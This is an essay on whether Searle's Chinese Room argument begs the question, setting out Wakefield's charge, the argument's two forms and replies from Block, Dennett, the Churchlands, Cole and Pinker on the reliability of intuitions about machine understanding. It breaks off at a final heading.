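# Does the Chinese Room Argument Beg the Question? Searle, Wakefield and the Use of Intuition About Machine Minds

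## The Chinese Room argument and the charge of begging the question

The Chinese Room argument is an argument in the philosophy of mind against the idea that a computer could understand language, or think, simply because it runs the right program. The American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) published it in 1980 in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, together with 27 commentaries and his replies. He imagines himself in a room, answering questions in Chinese by following rules for handling Chinese characters, without understanding any Chinese. A computer that followed the same rules would have nothing he lacks, so he concludes it would not understand Chinese either.

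*The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports a remark by the psychologist Steven Pinker that well over 100 articles had appeared on the thought experiment by the mid-1990s. Many critics accept that the man in the room does not understand Chinese but dispute what Searle infers from this. Others challenge the claim about the man. In 2003 the philosopher Jerome Wakefield argued that Searle reaches this claim only by begging the question, that is, by assuming at a crucial step what he set out to prove. Whether Wakefield is right depends on exactly what Searle argued and on what begging the question is, and people are often imprecise about both.

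### What happens in the room

Searle was responding to claims about programs that Roger Schank, an AI researcher at Yale, and his colleagues were writing in the late 1970s to answer questions about short stories. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) gives the example of a man who orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying or leaving a tip. Any reader will conclude that the man didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't include this detail. Schank's program could give the same answer because it held a "script", a stored outline of what usually happens in restaurants. Searle had no objection to the programming, but he rejected enthusiasts' claims that the machine literally understands the story and that the program explains how people understand stories.

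Searle suggests testing a theory of mind by asking what it would be like if your own mind worked the way the theory describes. He therefore imagines himself in the computer's place, locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese and isn't sure he could tell it from Japanese. He then gets a second batch, with English rules for matching its characters to those in the first, and a third, with more rules for choosing which characters to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch "a script", the second "a story" and the third "questions". They call the characters he hands back "answers" and the English rules "the program". In time the programmers get so good at writing rules, and he at following them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

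The same people also give the operator (the man in the room, who follows the rules and knows no Chinese) stories in English, and he answers questions about those too. Short retellings tend to leave this part out, but it gives him an example of real understanding to compare with the Chinese case. His answers in the two languages look equally good from outside the room, but he knows what the English sentences mean, while the Chinese ones are just squiggles to him.

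The idea of a person running a program is less far-fetched than it may sound. In 1948 the mathematician Alan Turing described a "paper machine", a chess program written in plain language that a person could carry out by hand without knowing how to play chess. To run (or instantiate) a program is to go physically through the state changes it specifies. A person following a rule book seems to do this just as a processor does, though the philosopher Jerry Fodor, for one, came to deny it.

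Searle says it is "quite obvious" that he does not understand a word of the Chinese stories. He argues that Schank's computer doesn't understand them either, because it has nothing more to go on than he has. He anticipates the objection that understanding comes in degrees. He understands English fully, French less well and German worse still, but he understands no Chinese at all, and he says the computer's understanding is also zero.

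### The claims at issue

Searle used the term "strong AI" for the claim that a computer literally understands just because it runs the right program. He did not object to what he called "weak AI", the use of computers as a tool for studying the mind, much as meteorologists use them to study the weather.

According to strong AI, having a mind is nothing more than running the right program. Searle (1984), in *Can Computers Think?*, shows how bold this claim is by imagining a computer built from old beer cans and powered by windmills. If this computer ran the right program, strong AI implies that it would have to have a mind, not just that it might.

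Computationalism is a theory about minds in general, human ones included: mental states, with their content, are computational states. The connection with strong AI is close. If believing that it is raining just is being in a certain computational state, then anything that gets into that state believes that it is raining, whether it has neurons or beer cans inside. So an argument that sinks strong AI threatens computationalism as well, and it is as an argument against computationalism that it most interests Wakefield. (A computationalist can try to get out of the way by adding conditions, such as the right causal links between the symbols and the outside world. Several have.)

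"Content" here means intentional content, which is what a thought or symbol is about. It has no special connection with intending to do something. A belief that the hamburger was burned is about a hamburger, but a vague anxiety with no object has no intentional content.

Syntax is the form of symbols and the rules for handling them, while semantics is what the symbols mean. When Searle calls a program formal, he means that its rules pick out symbols only by their shape. A rule might be to take a squiggle from one basket and put it beside a squoggle from another, and a person can follow it without knowing what either sign means. Searle adds that even the zeros and ones in a computer are only numerals and don't stand for numbers.

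### Two forms of the argument

The argument that stays closest to the story is the narrow argument. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's reconstruction it runs, nearly enough, as follows:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. I could run that program without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

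The word "thereby" matters because Searle could come to understand the stories by taking Chinese lessons in the evenings. The argument would still stand, since he would not understand them because he ran the program. He also lets his opponents choose the program. He claims that he could run any program and still understand nothing, so objecting that Schank's was too crude does not answer him. Because he says "could", nobody has to carry out the experiment, provided that it could happen and would turn out as he describes.

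By 1984 Searle was also arguing from general premises, with no operator in them. One premise, that brains cause minds, serves for further conclusions about the brain. The case against strong AI needs only the others:

1. Programs are formal (syntactic).
2. Minds have mental contents (semantics).
3. Syntax is neither constitutive of nor sufficient for semantics.
4. Therefore programs are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for minds.

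The 1984 text has only "Syntax is not sufficient for semantics". The longer wording comes from Searle's 1990 *Scientific American* article, *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* Syntax is sufficient for semantics if the right symbol-handling guarantees meaning, and constitutive of semantics if meaning consists entirely in symbol-handling. The shorter wording already rules out both, since syntax would guarantee meaning if meaning consisted in syntax. But the longer one has the advantage of explicitly addressing the computationalist's view that content consists in computation.

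Searle expected little resistance to the premises that programs are formal and that minds have contents. But Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, objects that a program is never purely formal, since it makes things happen in the machine that runs it. Most of the disagreement, though, is over the third premise, that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* says the thought experiment is usually seen as "shoring up axiom 3", a phrase it borrows from two of Searle's critics, Paul and Patricia Churchland. The operator in the room has all the syntax needed, but gets no semantics from it.

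So the same scene supports both the narrow argument's premise that Searle could run the program without understanding Chinese and the 1984 argument's premise that syntax does not suffice for semantics. Searle was not quite consistent about how much support he wanted from it. In 1984 he called the point about syntax a conceptual truth and the room a parable to remind people of what they already knew, but in 1990 he wrote that the room had demonstrated the point. Either way, a reader who doubts the verdict on the operator loses the only reason the narrow argument gives for its crucial premise, and the most vivid reason for the general principle about syntax.

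### What it is to beg the question

To beg the question is to use a premise that nobody would have reason to accept unless they already accepted the conclusion. (In everyday English the phrase now often means "to raise the question".) Ritola (2009), in *Two Accounts of Begging the Question*, retells a familiar example. A man applies for a bank loan, and the manager asks for a reference. He says Mrs Smith will vouch for him. The manager doesn't know Mrs Smith and asks how she can tell whether Mrs Smith is trustworthy. The applicant assures her that Mrs Smith is. But then the manager's only ground for trusting Mrs Smith is the applicant's word, and she wanted a reference to find out whether his word was any good.

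An argument can also beg the question through a single term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of someone who argues that capital punishment is wrong because it is murder. Everybody in the debate agrees that murder is wrong, but they disagree about whether an execution is murder, and the argument assumes one answer. A philosopher who merely asserted that shuffling symbols isn't "real" understanding would beg the question against computationalists in the same way. Searle makes that assertion but also offers a thought experiment, and the dispute is over how much the thought experiment adds.

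None of this makes an argument invalid. An argument is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false, and "P, therefore P", the example in *Circular Arguments Analysis* (2006), meets that standard. An argument can also be invalid without begging the question. Suppose the bank manager reasons that honest people pay their phone bills, that the applicant pays his, and that he is therefore honest. She can check both premises without first deciding whether he is honest, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them, because plenty of dishonest people also pay their phone bills.

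Or suppose she asks an astrologer, who tells her that the man is honest. This is not circular, because the astrologer did not assume the man was honest when casting his chart, but astrologers are bad at judging honesty. Several of Searle's critics object to the Chinese Room in a similar way, arguing that people's snap judgements about strange machines are poor evidence. This objection is separate from the charge of begging the question, and either could be right without the other.

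To show that an argument begs the question, it is not enough to show that its premises already contain its conclusion, because in a sense that is true of every valid argument. If every branch of the bank closes at five, and the building on the corner is a branch of the bank, then it closes at five, and anyone who grants both premises has granted the conclusion, whether or not they notice. If that were a fault, every proof in mathematics would have it. Edwards (1998), in *Pathological Circularity*, starts from the thought that all good arguments are weakly circular, and so looks for the fault in something other than circularity itself. On the definition above, the fault lies in the reasons for the premises. A customer can read the closing time in the bank's leaflet, and see from the sign over the door that the building is a branch, without already knowing when that branch closes, but the loan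 applicant's manager has no such independent way to check the premises.

A defender of strong AI who grants that Searle could run the program and understand nothing must accept Searle's conclusion, because his argument is valid. But it doesn't follow that the premise begs the question. To show that it does, a critic has to show that nobody would have reason to accept the premise without first giving up on strong AI.

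Philosophers disagree about whose reasons determine whether an argument begs the question. On what Ritola calls the subjective account, an argument begs the question if the arguer's own belief in a premise depends on the conclusion, or on the reasons for the conclusion. The same argument can therefore beg the question when one person makes it but not when another does. "Jones has never married, so he is a bachelor" is a fair inference for a clerk who has checked the municipal register. It begs the question for someone who took Jones for a bachelor because of his looks, inferred that he had never married, and then forgot where the idea came from. On the objective account, the arguer's history is irrelevant, and what matters is whether anyone could justifiably believe the premise independently of the conclusion.

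Searle seems easier to accuse on the subjective account, since he wrote in 1984 that the idea of mental processes in a computer simulation had seemed to him "quite crazy from the start". But his own history matters less here than whether the Chinese Room could give someone with an open mind about strong AI a reason to reject it. That question is much closer to the objective test.

Searle and his critics have accused each other of begging the question. In 1980 Searle made the charge against the systems reply, which holds that the man does not understand Chinese but the whole system of man, rules and records does. He complained that defenders of this reply simply insist that the system must understand. Ten years later the Churchlands made the same charge against him, and both charges could be correct.

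### Intuitions and imagined cases

Searle's support for his crucial premise is ultimately that, when he imagines the scene, it is obvious to him that he understands no Chinese. Philosophers call this an intuition, meaning a judgement about a case that seems true to someone who has not inferred it from a theory.

A counterexample to a general claim is a case that meets the claim's condition but lacks what the claim says must go with it. For example, someone might claim that whoever believes something true knows it. But a woman might glance at a station clock and believe, correctly, that it is ten past three, when the clock in fact stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Most people judge at once, without having a theory of knowledge, that she is merely lucky and doesn't know the time. If they are right, she is a counterexample and the claim is false.

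It doesn't matter that this woman is imaginary, because a claim about what knowledge *is* covers possible cases as well as actual ones. An imagined black swan, by contrast, would not refute the claim that all swans are white, which is only about actual swans. Strong AI is also a claim about possible systems, even ones made of beer cans, so Searle does not need to build the room. One possible system that runs the program without understanding would be enough. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the operator as an intended counterexample to both behaviourism, on which acting intelligently is all there is to intelligence, and functionalism, on which the intelligent behaviour must also come from the right inner procedures. The operator acts like a Chinese speaker and follows whatever procedures the functionalist specifies.

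In the early eighteenth century, Gottfried Leibniz imagined a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill. He wrote that a visitor walking around inside would find only parts working on one another, and nothing to explain a perception. Unlike Leibniz's visitor, Searle's operator does the machine's work himself and reports on his own understanding, which people ordinarily know about rather well. This makes his verdict seem more reliable than a guess about machinery, and Searle regards it as a plain fact about himself.

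Still, a counterexample is only as good as the judgement about the case, and people disagree about the room in a way that hardly anyone does about the stopped clock. A computationalist can hold that running the program gives the operator Chinese thoughts, however things seem to him from the inside. Wakefield charges that Searle, as he presents the argument, can answer such a computationalist only with the intuition that the operator has no such thoughts, and that relying on this intuition already assumes computationalism is false. Computationalism, as Wakefield reads it, is a scientific theory of what content is. Such theories often give surprising results in odd cases, so only someone who had already rejected this one would have reason to count the surprise against it.

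## Searle's case that the argument rests on a fact

Searle denied that he was relying on an intuition. Several commentators, including the philosophers Ned Block and Daniel Dennett, had made that charge in 1980 in pieces published with his article. He replied that he did find strong AI incredible, but that this was not enough and he needed an argument. He said the argument starts from something he knows, which is that he does not understand Chinese.

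### Why there is a man in the room

Strong AI is unusually easy to test by Searle's method of imagining that your own mind works as a theory describes. Nobody could use this method to test a theory that understanding depends on the chemistry of nerve cells, because people can't carry out chemical reactions in their heads at will. But a program is a list of steps, and according to strong AI it makes no difference who or what carries them out. So a person can carry them out and tell us what he understood.

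Near the end of the article, Searle explains why he puts a person in the room. A man already has thoughts about things, so if the right program were enough to produce understanding, giving it to him should add to what he understands. Searle thinks we can see that it adds nothing.

The stories in English serve as a control. Both sets of answers would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in a written conversation, but the operator understands only English. Searle concludes that good answers are not sufficient for understanding, even when the right program produces them. He is more cautious about whether programs play any part in his understanding of English, writing that the example suggests they don't but does not demonstrate it.

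In his replies to the commentators, Searle tells readers always to insist on the first-person point of view. He thinks the trouble starts when people ask instead how they would find out what it is like for somebody else. An objection he heard at Yale was that we know other people understand Chinese only from their behaviour, so a computer that behaves as well should be credited with understanding too. Searle answers that he is asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we find out that they do.

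Searle applies the first-person rule strictly. Fodor suggested in his commentary that symbols could get their meaning from the right causal links with things in the world. Searle replied that even if the symbol for egg foo yung in the room really were connected with egg foo yung, the man would have no way of knowing this, so the symbol would still be a squiggle to him. If the connection did somehow teach him what the symbol meant, he would have knowledge of its meaning in addition to the symbol and the cause, and that knowledge is what the symbols and causes were supposed to explain.

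### "The very same fact as before"

Searle answers the charge about intuition by saying that his not understanding Chinese is "a plain fact" about him, not something he feels inclined to say. If he were given rules for handling Chinese symbols but no way of attaching any meaning to them, he still wouldn't understand Chinese, and he insists that this would be the same fact as before.

Searle considers it an empirical fact that he doesn't understand Chinese, and he accepts that he could be wrong. He says we might discover that he has been a competent speaker of Mandarin all along, but to establish this, someone would at least have to show that he unconsciously knew the meanings of a large number of Chinese expressions. So he treats "I don't understand Chinese" much as most people treat "I can't swim", as a claim that evidence could overturn but someone else's hunch could not.

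Some commentators tried to produce cases in which someone running the program would understand Chinese. Dennett suggested that the program might control a robot, and that the robot might be Searle's own body. Searle replied that this leaves out what goes on in his mind. If a rule tells him to pass the salt whenever somebody holds up a certain squiggle, he will soon guess that the squiggle means "pass the salt", and he will be learning Chinese in the ordinary way. If the rules give him no such clues, he will learn no Chinese, even though the body is his own.

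Robert Wilensky, a computer scientist at Berkeley, imagined people outside the room asking in written Chinese, "Do you understand Chinese?" Following the rules, the operator hands back the Chinese for "Of course I understand Chinese!" When the same people ask him in English, he says that he doesn't. Wilensky took this to show that there are two systems to ask. Searle replied that there is no understanding as long as no meaning attaches to the symbols, however a Chinese reader would interpret them.

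Searle did accept that he and Dennett had contrary intuitions on one point. Dennett said that he understands English but his brain doesn't. To Searle this was like saying that he digests pizza but his stomach and digestive tract don't. But Searle would not accept that his own ignorance of Chinese was a matter of intuition.

### Why the computer's understanding is "zero"

Searle grants that understanding comes in degrees, and even that whether someone understands something is often a matter for decision, but he says he needs only clear cases. We say that an automatic door "knows" when to open because of its photoelectric cell, and that an adding machine "knows how" to add but not to divide. He thinks we talk this way because we made these things to serve our own purposes. If people meant that Schank's computer understood stories only in this sense, he would see nothing to discuss. But the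 AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had written that computers have exactly the same kind of cognition as human beings. Searle says that in Newell and Simon's sense, the computer understands nothing, just as his car understands nothing.

The difference between a little understanding and none is important to Searle's argument. Robert Abelson, who worked with Schank, pointed out in his commentary that people's understanding of arithmetic is far from perfect. He thought we should be humble and give a computer the benefit of the doubt if it performs as well as we do. Others said that Schank's program was not good enough and that a better one would overcome Searle's objection. This reply would be promising if the operator picked up even a little Chinese from running a crude program, since a better program might give him more. But Searle claims that the operator picks up no Chinese at all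 from running the program.

If Searle understands no Chinese from running one program, it does not strictly follow that he would understand none from running another, so it matters that he lets his opponents choose the program.

### When the operator becomes the whole system

Searle answers the systems reply, the claim that the whole system understands Chinese, by putting the rest of the system inside the man. The man memorises the rules and all the Chinese symbols, and does the calculations in his head, so he can even work outdoors. Everything in the system is now in him, but he still doesn't know which symbol means "hamburger". Searle infers that the system doesn't understand Chinese either, because it is just a part of him.

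His opponents can say that the man now contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle replies that the two are nothing like each other. The English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". But it is the man who knows about the squiggles, as Wilensky pointed out. If there is a separate Chinese understander in there, it need not know that anyone is shuffling symbols, any more than people know what their neurons are doing. (Critics also dispute which of the two is running the program.)

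The AI researchers Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher accused Searle of assuming that no other mind could be based on his mental processes without his knowing about it. Searle replies that he doesn't assume this, and that for all he knows it may be false. He assumes only that you can't understand Chinese if you don't know what any Chinese words mean, and he says this applies to any subsystem inside him as much as to himself.

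If, as Searle concedes, another mind could be at work in him without his knowledge, the fact that he finds no Chinese meanings when he looks for them doesn't show that the subsystem has none. He needs a separate reason for saying so, and he offers the general principle that handling symbols does not give them a meaning. That may be true, but he can't find it out by introspection.

Searle also asks what reason there is to think that the subsystem understands, other than that it gives the right answers. His stomach also takes things in, processes them and puts things out, and at some level of description it runs a program, but nobody thinks it understands. Searle can fairly ask his opponents for a reason, but this argument doesn't depend on first-person evidence, and it shows at most that they haven't made their case.

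### The joke in two languages

Bishop (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning wont fix it*, supports Searle with a new version of the contrast between English and Chinese. Someone tells Searle a joke in English, and he gets it, finds it funny and responds accordingly. Someone else passes the same joke into the room in Chinese. If he follows the rule book correctly, he hands back a suitable response, perhaps the Chinese for "very funny", but he doesn't get the joke or feel any urge to laugh.

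Bishop, a computer scientist at Goldsmiths in London, uses the example to separate the question of how we could establish that somebody is in a certain mental state from the question of what it would take to produce that state in a machine. Searle thinks his critics confuse the two. The two responses to the joke might look equally good to an observer, but Searle is amused only when the joke is in English. Bishop concludes that the operator lacks an essential felt part of understanding and only acts as if he understood. He quotes the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who holds that it feels like something to know or mean something.

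A joke is a good choice because amusement is hard to overlook. We can just about imagine Searle having Chinese thoughts he hasn't noticed, but it is much odder to suppose he has found something hilarious without noticing.

But people often understand a joke without finding it funny. So unless understanding has to include a feeling, the operator's lack of laughter doesn't show that he fails to understand the joke. A computationalist about content can deny that understanding has to include a feeling, and could agree that the operator feels nothing while still holding that he is in a state that is about whatever the joke is about.

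Wilensky had noticed something similar in 1980. He was not much bothered by the idea that a computer could know something, but he found it harder to accept that it could believe something, and much harder to accept that it could feel love, rage or pain. He suspected that the Chinese Room's appeal comes from the subjective side of mental states and has nothing to do with what they are about. Searle replied that he could have made the argument about pains or tickles, but preferred to attack strong AI where its supporters thought it strongest. Bishop's joke is more vivid than the hamburger story partly because it moves the argument back towards subjective experience, where strong AI is easier to attack.

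### What Searle knows and what he supposes

Searle knew in 1980 that he didn't understand Chinese, and his critics didn't doubt it. He didn't need a theory to know this, and anyone could have checked by handing him a Chinese newspaper.

But Searle had never run a program like the one he describes. That he would still understand no Chinese after running it is a judgement about an imagined situation, even if he calls it the same fact as his not understanding Chinese now. What someone understands now doesn't settle what he would understand if things were different. We are sure that Searle would have understood Chinese if he had grown up in Beijing, and that he would not if he had merely put on a hat, because we know how each affects a person's Chinese. To be equally sure about the room, we would need to know what effect running the program has, which is what Searle and the defenders of strong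 AI disagree about.

Searle's judgement still has some support from ordinary experience, because people do sometimes follow rules for symbols they don't understand. Members of a choir can sing in Latin from a phonetic text for years without coming to understand the language. But Searle is extrapolating a long way from such cases, since a rule book good enough to fool native speakers would be far larger than anything a person has ever worked through by hand.

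Part of the verdict also comes from how Searle describes the case. He says the rules "allow no possibility of attaching any semantic content" to the symbols. This could mean that the operator can't work out what the symbols mean the way he worked out "pass the salt". A computationalist can accept that and say the symbols get their content anyway, from the running of the program. Or it could mean that the symbols have no content for the operator whatever he does with them. A computationalist will then say that no program good enough to answer the questions could have such rules.

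Even in the imagined situation, the operator would know first-hand only that the symbols seem meaningless to him. He might still understand them unconsciously, since Searle himself allows that people can know meanings that way. The philosopher Larry Hauser has questioned whether introspection can rule this out.

The verdict on the computer is another step away from anything Searle knows first-hand. He argues that the computer has nothing the operator lacks, so if the program fails to produce understanding in one case, it fails in every case. He is just as confident about much simpler machines. When the AI researcher John McCarthy wrote that thermostats can be said to have beliefs, Searle replied, explicitly offering no argument, that the study of the mind starts from facts such as that thermostats don't have beliefs, and that a theory which denies this is false. He later grouped his thermostat's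 lack of beliefs with his own not understanding Chinese, as things he was not just inclined to say. But nobody has first-person knowledge of a thermostat, so by a "plain fact" Searle sometimes means only something he thinks everybody already knows, which is much closer to what his critics were calling an intuition.

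## The view that intuitions about the room cannot be trusted

Philosophers who distrust the Chinese Room suspect that some of Searle's "plain facts" seem obvious but are false, like the old belief that the earth stood still. When Searle called several of David Chalmers's claims about consciousness absurd, Chalmers replied in *Response to Searle* that "nothing about consciousness is obvious", and that the long struggle with the mind/body problem should have made this clear.

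An intuition can be false, unreliable or unsupported, and a reading from a bathroom scale can have the same faults. If the scale reads 70 kilograms and a more accurate one reads 80, the first reading is false. If the needle sticks at 70 whoever gets on, the reading is unreliable, though it may happen to be correct. If nobody has ever checked the scale, the reading is merely unsupported. Searle's critics don't always make clear which of these faults they find in intuitions about the room, and few of them claim to have a more accurate way to tell whether it understands Chinese.

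### Block on overruling an intuition

Ned Block's 1980 commentary, *What Intuitions about Homunculi Do Not Show*, objects that Searle's argument "depends for its force on intuitions that certain entities do not think" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A homunculus is a little man whom philosophers imagine inside a head or a machine, doing its work. Block argues that evidence can, and sometimes should, overrule an intuition. Astronomers could accept that the earth moves even though it doesn't feel as if it does. In the same way, if psychologists had strong evidence that thinking is computation, they could accept that some very odd systems think, even if that sounds silly.

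Block adds that we may have to adjust our concept of understanding to fit what we discover. People used to call whales fish, and this was the ordinary use of the word. Zoologists then classed whales as mammals, and ordinary usage followed. Mammals are a natural kind, a group of things that belong together because of their underlying nature. If certain robots turned out to belong to the same natural kind as people, Block thinks we might need to say that they understand.

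Block had himself relied on an intuition about a strange system two years earlier, when he imagined the whole population of China acting out the workings of a brain. Each citizen has a list of people to phone whenever his own phone rings, and the pattern of calls matches the pattern of nerve firings in someone who is in pain. It is hard to believe that the nation as a whole is then in pain, and Block counted this against the theory that being in pain is just having the right pattern. So he gave weight to an intuition about pain but not to Searle's intuition about thought. That may be consistent, since it is easier to imagine scientists surprising us about what understanding is than about what pain is.

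A defender of Searle can use the point about natural kinds in his favour. Iron pyrites looks like gold but has a different make-up. Perhaps the things that understand have something about their brains in common, and a robot that talks well lacks it, as pyrites lacks the make-up of gold. Block's objection shows only that enough evidence for computationalism would outweigh Searle's intuition, not that the intuition is false. In 1980 nobody had evidence for computationalism anywhere near as good as the evidence that the earth moves.

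### What the story leaves out

In his commentary, Dennett called the room an "intuition pump", a term he coined while discussing the room with the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. An intuition pump is a story that draws a strong judgement out of people without giving them much argument for it. Dennett complains that this one works by misdirecting their attention. They picture a man, some baskets of symbols and a rule about squiggles, and overlook the program, which would have to be enormously complicated and would do nearly all the work of producing the answers.

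After reading the story of the man with the burned hamburger, someone outside the room might ask whether the man is likely to go back next week, whether the waiter deserved a tip anyway, and whether whoever is answering has ever stormed out of a restaurant. The philosopher David Cole has pointed out that Searle describes the conversation only sketchily. Schank's programs could answer only a few questions about what other people did in restaurants, but Searle wants his conclusion to cover programs that can talk about anything. A rule book for that would be far more complicated than a phrase book, and nobody knows from experience what it would be like to follow it.

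One way to test an intuition pump is to change the details and see whether the judgement changes too. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a patient called Otto, who has a disease that disables his neurons one by one. Surgeons replace each lost neuron with an artificial one, which Searle controls by radio from his room, following a program. Otto talks just as he did before. (The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn had used a similar case in 1980, with computer chips, and suggested, tongue in cheek, that you would keep speaking but eventually stop meaning anything by it.) Even when Searle is working the last of the neurons, he obviously still has no idea what Otto is talking about, but it is far from obvious that Otto no longer understands English. So the new details make it harder to be sure that *nobody* understands.

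Searle can reply that a longer rule book would only give him more squiggles, since even a million volumes would contain only rules about shapes. But nobody can imagine mastering a million volumes, so this reply relies on the judgement that Dennett distrusts. Dennett still rejected the argument some fifteen years later, when he wrote in a letter to The New York Review of Books that it was "full of well-concealed fallacies". His point about complexity is a reason to trust the judgement less, but it doesn't show that the judgement is false.

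### The luminous room

Paul and Patricia Churchland agree with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese. They think the brain works as a network and not by applying rules to symbols, so they don't want to defend programs like Schank's. But they object to the way he argues, and in their 1990 *Scientific American* reply they imagined someone using the same kind of argument against James Clerk Maxwell, the nineteenth-century physicist who proposed that light consists of electromagnetic waves.

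The sceptic puts a man in a dark room and has him wave a magnet up and down. If Maxwell is right, the moving magnet sends out electromagnetic waves, so there should be light. But the room stays pitch dark, and the sceptic concludes that light can't be electromagnetic waves. His argument matches Searle's line by line ("luminance" here means brightness):

| Searle on programs | The sceptic on light |
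|---|---|
| Programs are formal (syntactic). | Electricity and magnetism are forces. |
| Minds have mental contents (semantics). | The essential property of light is luminance. |
| Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of nor sufficient for semantics. | Forces by themselves are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for luminance. |
| Therefore programs are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for minds. | Therefore electricity and magnetism are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for light. |

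The sceptic's third line is false, even though anyone in the dark room would find it convincing. The magnet does send out waves, but a man can wave it only a few times a second, and visible light oscillates hundreds of trillions of times a second. The waves in the room are much too long and too weak for anyone to see. The sceptic has wrongly assumed that electromagnetic waves are present only when people can see light. The Churchlands suspect that we make a similar mistake about meaning because we know so little about how brains produce it.

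Searle replied in the same issue that the analogy fails. Physicists could explain light by finding out what electromagnetic radiation causes, but formal symbols have no physical powers, so there is nothing more to find out about zeros and ones. This is a good reply if a program is just a pattern of symbols, but strong AI is about running programs. Hauser (1997), in *Searle's Chinese Box*, points out that a program stored on a disk and the same program running have exactly the same syntax. So the difference between them can't be syntactic, and a running program isn't purely formal.

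Searle can still say that beer cans and silicon chips have different physical powers, and that according to strong AI either could produce a mind. All they have in common is the way one state leads to another. He thinks this plainly could never be enough for meaning, but the sceptic also thought that magnets could never be enough to produce light.

The analogy with the luminous room is weaker when it comes to the operator's own report. People usually know whether they understand a language, but the man with the magnet has no special knowledge of which electromagnetic waves are in the room. Physicists also accept Maxwell's theory because it passed many tests, and strong AI has no comparable record. The luminous room therefore doesn't make it more likely that programs produce understanding. But the Churchlands do establish that a principle of this form can seem certain and be false, so seeming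 certain is not enough to support Searle's third premise.

### Speed

Steven Pinker thinks the luminous room also explains why the Chinese Room fools people. Just as the man waves the magnet too slowly for anyone to see light, Searle has slowed the computation so much that we no longer think of it as understanding.

In 1987 Dennett cited an estimate by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski that the brain performs about a million billion operations a second. At one operation a second, a man with a rule book would need more than 30 million years to perform the operations a brain performs in one second. The operator people picture, looking up a symbol and reaching into a basket, would be too slow to hold a conversation.

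Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, makes a different point about speed. He argues that it is "of the essence" for intelligence, because a creature that can't work out what is happening around it in time to fend for itself isn't intelligent in practice, however complex it is. He imagines two machines running the same program, one of them built from beer cans tied together with string and a million times slower. If the fast one takes a second to reply, the slow one takes eleven and a half days. In one sense they can do the same things, but only the fast one could steer a body through the real world, and Dennett says we might for that reason call it literally a mind. He cares about relative speed, so in a universe where everything important happened a hundred times more slowly, a mind could be a hundred times slower and lose nothing.

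If Pinker is right, our judgement about the slow room may be mistaken. On Dennett's view, the judgement may be correct, because the slow room really does lack something, but we can't conclude anything from it about a fast computer. Dennett's version conflicts with Searle's claim that a computer has nothing the operator lacks, but it doesn't contradict the operator.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin disagrees with Dennett, arguing in 1989 that even extreme slowness doesn't violate any necessary condition for thinking or being conscious. In support, the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that meeting aliens who processed information a thousand times faster than we do wouldn't show that we don't understand the languages we speak. Searle's argument is also about understanding rather than speed of thought.

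This doesn't help Searle much, because if slowness doesn't rule out thinking, the room's slowness is no reason to deny that it thinks. His better answer is to imagine the operator doing a million billion operations a second and ask whether he now knows the Chinese for "hamburger". Searle would say no, and that he never relied on the operator being slow. He may be right, but nobody knows what it would be like to work at that speed, so it is hard to see how anyone could be confident about the answer. Pinker has described a way our judgement could go wrong without showing that it does.

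### Neurons that don't believe in people

Cole argued in 1984 that we shouldn't trust the intuitions of whoever is doing the work inside a system. He imagines that each of his neurons is conscious and knows when its neighbours douse it with chemicals, when it fires, and when it releases chemicals in turn. If someone told the neurons that together they produce a person who understands English, they would find this as hard to believe as Searle finds the claim about the room, since none of them understands English. But they would be wrong, because Cole does understand English.

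This example is the closest the critics come to an independent check on the intuition, because we know the right answer and can see that the neurons get it wrong. But they are wrong only about Cole, since a neuron that reports that it doesn't understand English is right about itself. If the operator is like a neuron, then he too is right about himself, and his mistake is to go on to say that nothing in the system understands Chinese.

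Searle answers that an operator who has memorised the rules isn't like a neuron, because he does the whole job himself, whereas no single neuron does all of Cole's thinking. Cole disagrees, saying that even an operator who memorises everything doesn't become the system. But Cole's example casts more doubt on what Searle infers from the operator's ignorance than on the ignorance itself.

Pinker takes a simpler story from science fiction. Aliens built very differently from us find out that human heads are full of meat, and they can't believe that meat thinks. We know they are wrong, and Pinker suggests that our disbelief that machines can think may be no better founded.

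The example of the aliens doesn't count against Searle's judgement about the operator, because the operator is also made of meat. Nor does Searle hold that only flesh can think. In 1980 he allowed that something with a quite different chemistry might. But some of his other judgements look much like the aliens'. He considered the objection that a program might simulate a Chinese speaker's brain neuron by neuron. In reply, he imagined a man working a huge set of water pipes and valves, connected in the same way as the neurons, and said it was obvious that nothing there would understand Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that this judgement no longer rests on what the man knows about himself. Searle is relying on his intuition that a system of water pipes doesn't understand anything.

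Searle also said that if we met a robot that behaved just like a person, it would be reasonable to credit it with understanding until we found out that it worked by following a program. The aliens reason in the same way when they find the meat. Searle's defence is that, unlike the aliens, he has a reason, because he knows that following rules for symbols isn't enough for meaning. But an alien could equally claim to know that squirting chemicals isn't enough for meaning. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made much the same point in 2002, when he argued that Searle's reasoning would prove that brains can't understand either, since the chemicals they work with are meaningless in themselves. Searle is sure that brains understand because he has one, but a thinking set of water pipes would have the same reason to be sure that water pipes can understand.

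### Could the operator understand without knowing it?

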